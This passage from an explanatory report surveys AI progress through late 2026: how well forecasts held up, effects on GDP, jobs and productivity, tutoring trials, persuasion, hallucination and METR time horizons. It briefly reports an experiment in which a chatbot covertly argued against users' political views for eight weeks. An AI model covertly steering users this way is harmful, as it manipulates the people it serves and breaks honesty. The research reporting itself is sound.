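| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
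| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, in this case 80 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected time horizons to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open in May 2026, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

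The largest error was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. Todd gave 7 per cent. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

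Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what a steady trend implies. If scores are doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but he had been thinking of 10 to 12. (The doubling has to stop eventually, as no score can exceed 100 per cent.)

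Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. In October 2026 Todd could already tell that 32 per cent was too low for the end of the year, but he couldn't yet tell whether any forecast for that date was too high. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain the error in the mathematics forecast, which will be nearly 30 years if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up.

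### AI 2027 and the predictions of company leaders

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company's coding agents start to change programmers' work in 2025, and AI takes over programming and reaches superintelligence in 2027. A later self-assessment graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing how long each development took with how long it was predicted to take. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion by October, about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

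The overall score depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average across categories, and their first estimate by that method was about 65 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and taking their median gave 84. Time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace on the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104 per cent of the pace on a curve that the pair's model actually produced. Todd puts the overall score at 70 to 90 per cent and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Nobody has been able to score its most dramatic predictions, because they are about 2027.

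Todd also thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. That is close for a technology forecast, but it could still ruin an employer who planned around the shorter date. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics. He predicted them in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

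Leaders' most publicised predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026. It counted one success, the olympiad gold medal, and four failures:

- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
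- Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete

Five is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. Agents that could book a trip or order dinner struggled to find users in 2025, as *AI 2027* expected, but by September Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year. A participant in the discussion of *2025 in AI predictions* thought Amodei was probably wrong about code, but wouldn't have been surprised by a high figure.

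Car executives' predictions missed by more. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* reports that Mark Fields, then head of Ford, promised cars without pedals on the streets by 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi service Lyft, expected private car ownership to nearly end in major American cities by 2025. For that to happen, engineers had to build self-driving cars, regulators had to approve them and millions of people had to give up their own cars within nine years.

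Sceptics have been wrong too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22 per cent at Meta, 17 per cent at Microsoft and 15 per cent at Google's parent company. Those figures refute Zitron's claim about the companies, but they don't show whether their spending on AI will pay off.

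Both sides may be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer would fall within more than half of them. He saw the same overconfidence in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

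### Who chose the questions and who marked the answers

Many of the people who scored these forecasts had a stake in the results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most mental work by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario, and Epoch AI wrote its analysis with their organisation. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, also scores its own forecasts, counting 33 of 69 as right and 13 as partly right. This doesn't mean that the scores are wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo's first result was unfavourable to them, since it showed that the world had moved more slowly than they predicted.

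The 2022 tournament is better evidence that people underestimated AI's capabilities. The organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers, included other subjects for comparison, and had no scenario of their own to defend. But they and Epoch AI's partners both measured AI's progress mostly with benchmarks. Researchers usually publish a benchmark while models are doing badly at it, so scores have far more room to rise than to fall. Benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters might have underestimated progress less if the questions had been about household robots.

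Todd also covers only eighteen months. Forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend of 2023 were wrong about 2025 and 2026, but they would have looked wise if progress had stalled, as it had in the 1970s.

### Does faster progress mean larger effects?

Most other forecasters, like Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His results therefore don't support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI's capabilities are also underestimating its effects.

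Suppose a forecaster expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath with no visible change in GDP, but thought GDP would visibly change if the score reached 94 per cent. The score reached 94 per cent, and GDP still did not visibly change. The forecaster should now expect AI to be more capable than before, but expect any given capability to change the economy less or more slowly.

Being right about GDP was easy, however. Assuming no change beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and the same assumption would have done well on American employment in almost any 18-month period of the past century. It would have failed badly in early 2020, when employment changed suddenly. A correct forecast that AI would have no large effect by 2026 is therefore weak evidence about its effects by 2035.

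AI assisted with more work tasks than most people expected, and AI revenue grew much faster than they expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists do. It offers revenue as a possible counterexample, since customers wouldn't spend $100 billion a year on something they found useless. But a firm can pay for AI without producing any more than before.

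LEAP's panellists have slightly raised their expectations of AI's likely impact by 2040. They rate it on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable expectation, which would still be about twice the recent American rate.

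## What has AI measurably changed so far?

AI's largest measured effect on the American economy is a building boom. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the computers inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That share is already higher than the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. But the spending has raised GDP by much less than its size suggests, and the economic effect of people using AI is even harder to find.

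### The data-centre boom and GDP

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. This makes sense once one knows how statisticians add up GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company in Texas buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures only what a country produces. If the company also pays local builders $20 million to build the data center, GDP rises by $20 million.

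Furman counted only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of it went on imported equipment. He used FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the economy with one that had no boom. The model allows for side effects, such as higher interest rates in response to extra demand. When he added the rise in the stock market, which leaves shareholders with more to spend, the estimated effect on GDP doubled to about 0.6 per cent. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

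These are totals for the whole boom since mid-2024, not yearly gains. They make the popular 2025 claim that AI was keeping the country out of recession look exaggerated. Many commentators drew that conclusion after Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. That calculation didn't subtract imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) did, and found that imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they rose sharply.

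In the model, if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, which would not be a recession. Furman warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth".

The boom has also pushed up prices. Economists at the Federal Reserve found large price increases for memory chips and other things data centres need, and an increase for software that may partly reflect new AI features. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that these increases were enough to raise the overall inflation rate, which would mean that even people who don't use AI have paid slightly more because of it.

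### How many people use AI, and how much time it saves them

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 69 per cent of whom said their businesses used it.

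Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The Census figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a national bank, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Many people also use chatbots at work without being told to. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that in November 2025 about 41 per cent of American workers reported using generative AI for their jobs.

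Comparisons over time can also mislead, because the survey question has changed. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began to ask about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so a firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could now answer yes. Adoption was already growing before the change, and Allen reports a rise of 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

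Most of this use is light. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them. In early 2026 AI saved American workers 2.16 per cent of all working hours, up from 1.62 per cent a year earlier, according to the *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series in FRED, a public database of economic statistics. For a 40-hour week, that is an average of 52 minutes per worker, including those who don't use AI.

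Those savings are based on workers' own estimates of how much longer their tasks would have taken. Even if the estimates are right and workers spent every saved minute on equally productive work, the increase in savings over the year would have added only about half a percentage point to productivity growth. That would be welcome, but productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

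American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread, and that AI's contribution has been small. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could assist. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so there is no clear sign of a change after ChatGPT's release.

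Experiments on single tasks have consistently found that AI makes people more productive. But a gain on one task may add little to a firm's output if the other steps take as long as before, and managers may overestimate the benefit. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of American executives that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The evidence therefore does not yet support claims that AI has already caused a productivity boom. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting gains, but they think most of the transition is still to come.

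### Young workers and the jobs that never appeared

AI has not caused mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 per cent from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could speed up.

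For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations more exposed to AI in November 2022, there were about 89 by June 2026. In less exposed occupations, 100 had become about 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

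This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The reasons for not hiring someone are harder to trace than the reasons for a dismissal, because a manager who decides not to advertise a post may leave no record of the decision. Researchers have to estimate how many jobs there would have been, then work out how much of the shortfall to attribute to each of several causes that arrived at almost the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Managers may not know what they would have done without AI, and firms may prefer to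 tell shareholders that they are investing in AI rather than that they hired too many people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these rival explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms, or adjusted for how strongly higher interest rates affect each occupation. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrank when they adjusted for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, around the start of the pandemic. The gap is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive facts and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

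A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), used government records instead of one company's and confirmed that young workers lost ground in the industries most exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in those industries fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Changes in interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. But hiring fell immediately after the release, when few employers had begun to use ChatGPT. If AI caused that first drop, employers must have held back because of what they expected AI to do.

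The best evidence against AI as the main cause comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes among chatbot users with changes among similar people who didn't use chatbots, a method known as difference-in-differences. If pay rose by 5 per cent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots on pay would be zero.

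They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cause the fall, since they hired and kept young workers at about the same rate as other workplaces.

This is strong evidence against the idea that firms simply replaced their junior staff with chatbots, but it doesn't rule out that AI reduced hiring. A firm that uses AI well might take customers from one that doesn't, and the second firm might then stop hiring. Comparing the two would miss this effect or even suggest the opposite. Firms may also delay hiring before they adopt AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI was much less capable.

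Humlum and Vestergaard did find that AI was changing the work itself. In workplaces with active chatbot policies, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to affect average earnings.

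The largest claims about missing jobs depend on an assumption about what employment would otherwise have been. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US reported that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warned that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree might also have contributed (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

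Earlier in 2026, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had put the shortfall at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He used a somewhat different group of industries and assumed that employment would keep growing at 1.9 per cent a year, as it had from 2015 to 2019. Assuming 1.4 per cent instead would have lowered his estimate by about a million jobs. He argues that growth before the pandemic is a fair guide because it was steady, and that a temporary shock would have produced a gap that narrowed. But the gap would also have widened if white-collar employment had simply settled into slower growth.

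AI may already have affected young people's jobs, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it is destroying white-collar work. Dario Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 11 per cent in three and a half years, and nobody has shown how much of that AI caused.

### Paid projects that AI can now complete

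Most research on jobs describes the effects of AI that is weaker than what employers can buy today. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one measure of how quickly AI has improved. They collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, gave them to AI agents, and had people judge whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

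In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. Dismissals of AI agents based on the 2.5 per cent figure were badly out of date in little more than a year.

However, a client who gave Fable ten of these projects could expect about four acceptable results, and would have to check all ten to find them. Freelance projects also come with instructions and a clear end. The index doesn't test working out what needs doing or persuading colleagues to do it, which take up much of many employees' time. Because it measures capability on paid work, it can't show how many freelancers have lost clients.

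### Learning with an AI tutor

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 suggest that the outcome of AI tutoring depends heavily on how schools use it.

The most encouraging trial took place in Sierra Leone, where teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reported that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

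*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found only small gains from the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the result is weak evidence about how well it teaches, but it matters to a school deciding whether to pay for the tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from.

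These trials differ too much for an average of their results to be useful. They show that AI tutors can teach, but also that an internet connection is not enough for them to transform education.

### Persuasion and elections

AI is very good at changing people's minds when they agree to a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people who tell a researcher they have changed their minds may not act differently afterwards.

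A more sinister possibility is that a chatbot quietly steers people who only asked it for help. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in an experiment with 3,160 people (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). Whenever an economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

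Fears of secret manipulation therefore seem exaggerated, at least for this method and this kind of issue. One likely reason is that people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so it has few chances to influence their views. But a small effect could still matter if a company applied it to a hundred million users. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than 1 percentage point each. However, changing someone's opinion about one policy may not change how they vote, and users would also hear from campaigns, friends and other media.

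People grew more worried about deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, recordings or videos of events that never happened, before the 2024 elections. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

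Two counts are hard to reconcile with many people's predictions that AI fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases of AI use in elections that *Wired* magazine had collected from around the world. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made the deceptive fakes cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. These counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed, and they don't measure effects on votes.

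By the American midterm elections of November 2026, ordinary chatbot mistakes had become a more obvious concern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that a non-profit group had asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote, and that 14 per cent of their answers in October were wrong or out of date. A wrong polling date could make someone miss the vote even if nobody meant to mislead them, but the number of votes lost this way is unknown.

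### What the statistics miss

GDP leaves out the benefits of free chatbots and can even fall because of them. If someone stops paying an accountant $200 a year and gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200, even though that person is better off. Earlier technologies also brought benefits that GDP didn't count, as Paul Krugman pointed out about the internet, so the omission alone isn't evidence that AI is more important than they were.

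Changes in quality cause a related problem. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its fee. If statisticians don't fully account for the lower price, they will record less output, even though clients get just as many contracts. Statisticians may also record an improvement without linking it to AI. If a car maker uses AI to design a better engine, the benefit may appear simply as higher output in the car industry.

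Economic statistics also miss many harms. If a criminal uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice and tricks a pensioner out of $10,000, GDP doesn't fall, because the money has only changed hands. It rises if the pensioner then buys a call-screening service. A student who passes a course by letting AI write the essays may cost the economy something years later, when an employer needs the missing skill. Because the statistics miss losses as well as gains, the true effect of AI isn't necessarily better than the measured one.

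Productivity can also look worse before it looks better when firms adopt a new technology. They have to train people and reorganise their work, and national accounts treat much of this effort as a cost rather than an investment. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth picked up about eight years later, in the mid-1990s.

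People who expect great things from AI often quote Solow to argue that productivity gains lag behind new technology, but a lag can be used to explain away any disappointing figure unless someone says how long it should last. Soto and colleagues suggest a test that could be run sooner. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth in industries such as finance and information should increasingly outpace growth in industries such as construction and hospitality. If it did, researchers would still have to show that the faster-growing industries had not been pulling ahead for other reasons.

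## Does the way AI systems work limit what they can do?

AI's effects on the economy may be modest so far because the systems can't do enough. Some researchers have tried to prove that no machine will ever match human intelligence, but those proofs depend on their assumptions. Others accept that one might, but argue that language models are good mainly at tasks a computer can grade, or that they make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. The argument about mistakes can become outdated within a year.

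### Attempts to prove that human-level AI is impossible

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can build human-like intelligence by training a machine on human behaviour, because the learning would take too long. To make this argument, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions.

1. Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it.
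2. She needs a method for finding a program, below some maximum length, that responds suitably more often than random guessing would. If 5 out of 100 possible responses suit a situation, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so the program has to beat 5 per cent by some margin.
3. Computer scientists already know of a puzzle that is too hard to solve efficiently. Someone receives inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which.
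4. If Dr Ingenia's method were efficient, she could use it to solve the puzzle. She would run it on the labelled inputs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat the coin, a perfect program must exist. Since nobody can solve the puzzle efficiently, no such method exists.

In symbols, the program A has to satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε

Here, s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of suitable responses to it, B is the set of all possible responses, and ε is the margin. A method is efficient if doubling the size of the problem multiplies the time it takes by no more than a roughly fixed factor, such as eight. For an intractable problem, that factor keeps growing, so a faster computer soon makes little difference. The result looks devastating because even a program that barely beats guessing, which is nowhere near human intelligence, seems to be out of reach.

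Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof rules out a different method from the one Dr Ingenia needs. She needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that can learn from almost any source of examples, including sources nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure to work well on people and still fail on the puzzle, so its failure on the puzzle would not show whether it can learn human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

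Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Someone could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, without changing the mathematics. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would also imply that no machine could efficiently learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

None of this proves that a machine can learn human-like intelligence. But to repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that some interesting part of it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the helpful assumptions that engineers build into their networks, as they did for images. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot even compute whether exactly one of two inputs is switched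 on, but networks with more layers do it easily.

Even a sound version of the proof would have little bearing on AI's effects on society. Van Rooij and colleagues regard current systems as decoys that imitate thought without explaining it, but a publisher can replace a translator with software that doesn't think like a translator.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion from the study of complex systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case from their 2022 book. They argue that intelligence comes from a brain and body that constantly change and respond to their surroundings. They say mathematics cannot adequately model such systems, and computers can only run mathematical models, so machines cannot have general intelligence.

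The main objection is that brains are physical and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, though simulating a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. I think many engineers would say a better reply is that nobody has to model a brain to build something that does its work, just as aircraft designers didn't have to model a bird. The 2022 book also argued that machines would not master human language. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted by text for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Imitating a person for five minutes may not amount to mastery, but defending the book's claim that way makes it much narrower.

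### Why models state falsehoods

Researchers call a confident falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, traces hallucinations to both stages of training.

A model trained to predict text can learn spelling from millions of consistent examples, but no pattern links a stranger's name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong when it answers. They reason that a model that wrote only true statements could also tell true statements from false ones, so some errors in writing are unavoidable wherever telling them apart is hard.

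Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

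OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Predicting words therefore doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, but a model that declines half of all questions isn't much use unless it can look things up.

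### Do small errors add up?

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time sounds reliable, but long jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the job, then the chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that systems which produce one word after another were doomed because each word gives them another chance to make a mistake.

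The calculation fails when the system can notice a mistake and undo it. Suppose a programming agent runs tests after every step, and these catch nine out of ten errors in time for the agent to fix them. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. But the agent can't fix an error that nothing reveals, and finding an error may be no help if the agent has already wired money to the wrong account. Correction also works poorly if the model checks its answer using the same misconception that produced it.

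The assumption of independence is doubtful too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, with each task run six times. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have produced six identical results. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do rather than from random slips. Multiplying probabilities underestimates its chance of completing a job that contains none of those tasks and overestimates its chance when the job contains one.

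### How METR measures time horizons

METR begins by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The number b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person two hours or less. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

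In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

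Critics have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. METR treats the times humans take on its tasks as exact, though some are estimates or come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with models from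 a few years ago more than comparisons among recent ones.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what AI can do in an office. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a computer to score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. It also compares the model with a new hire or a freelancer, not with an employee who has known the project for years. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job.

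### Tasks that a computer can't mark

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is improving faster on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. This is partly because reinforcement learning requires a score, and there is no quick test for whether a research question is good. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

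Kapoor and Narayanan then helped to test AI directly on open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to avoid ordinary peer review because acceptance depends heavily on chance. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit dozens of AI-written papers and mention only the one that is accepted.

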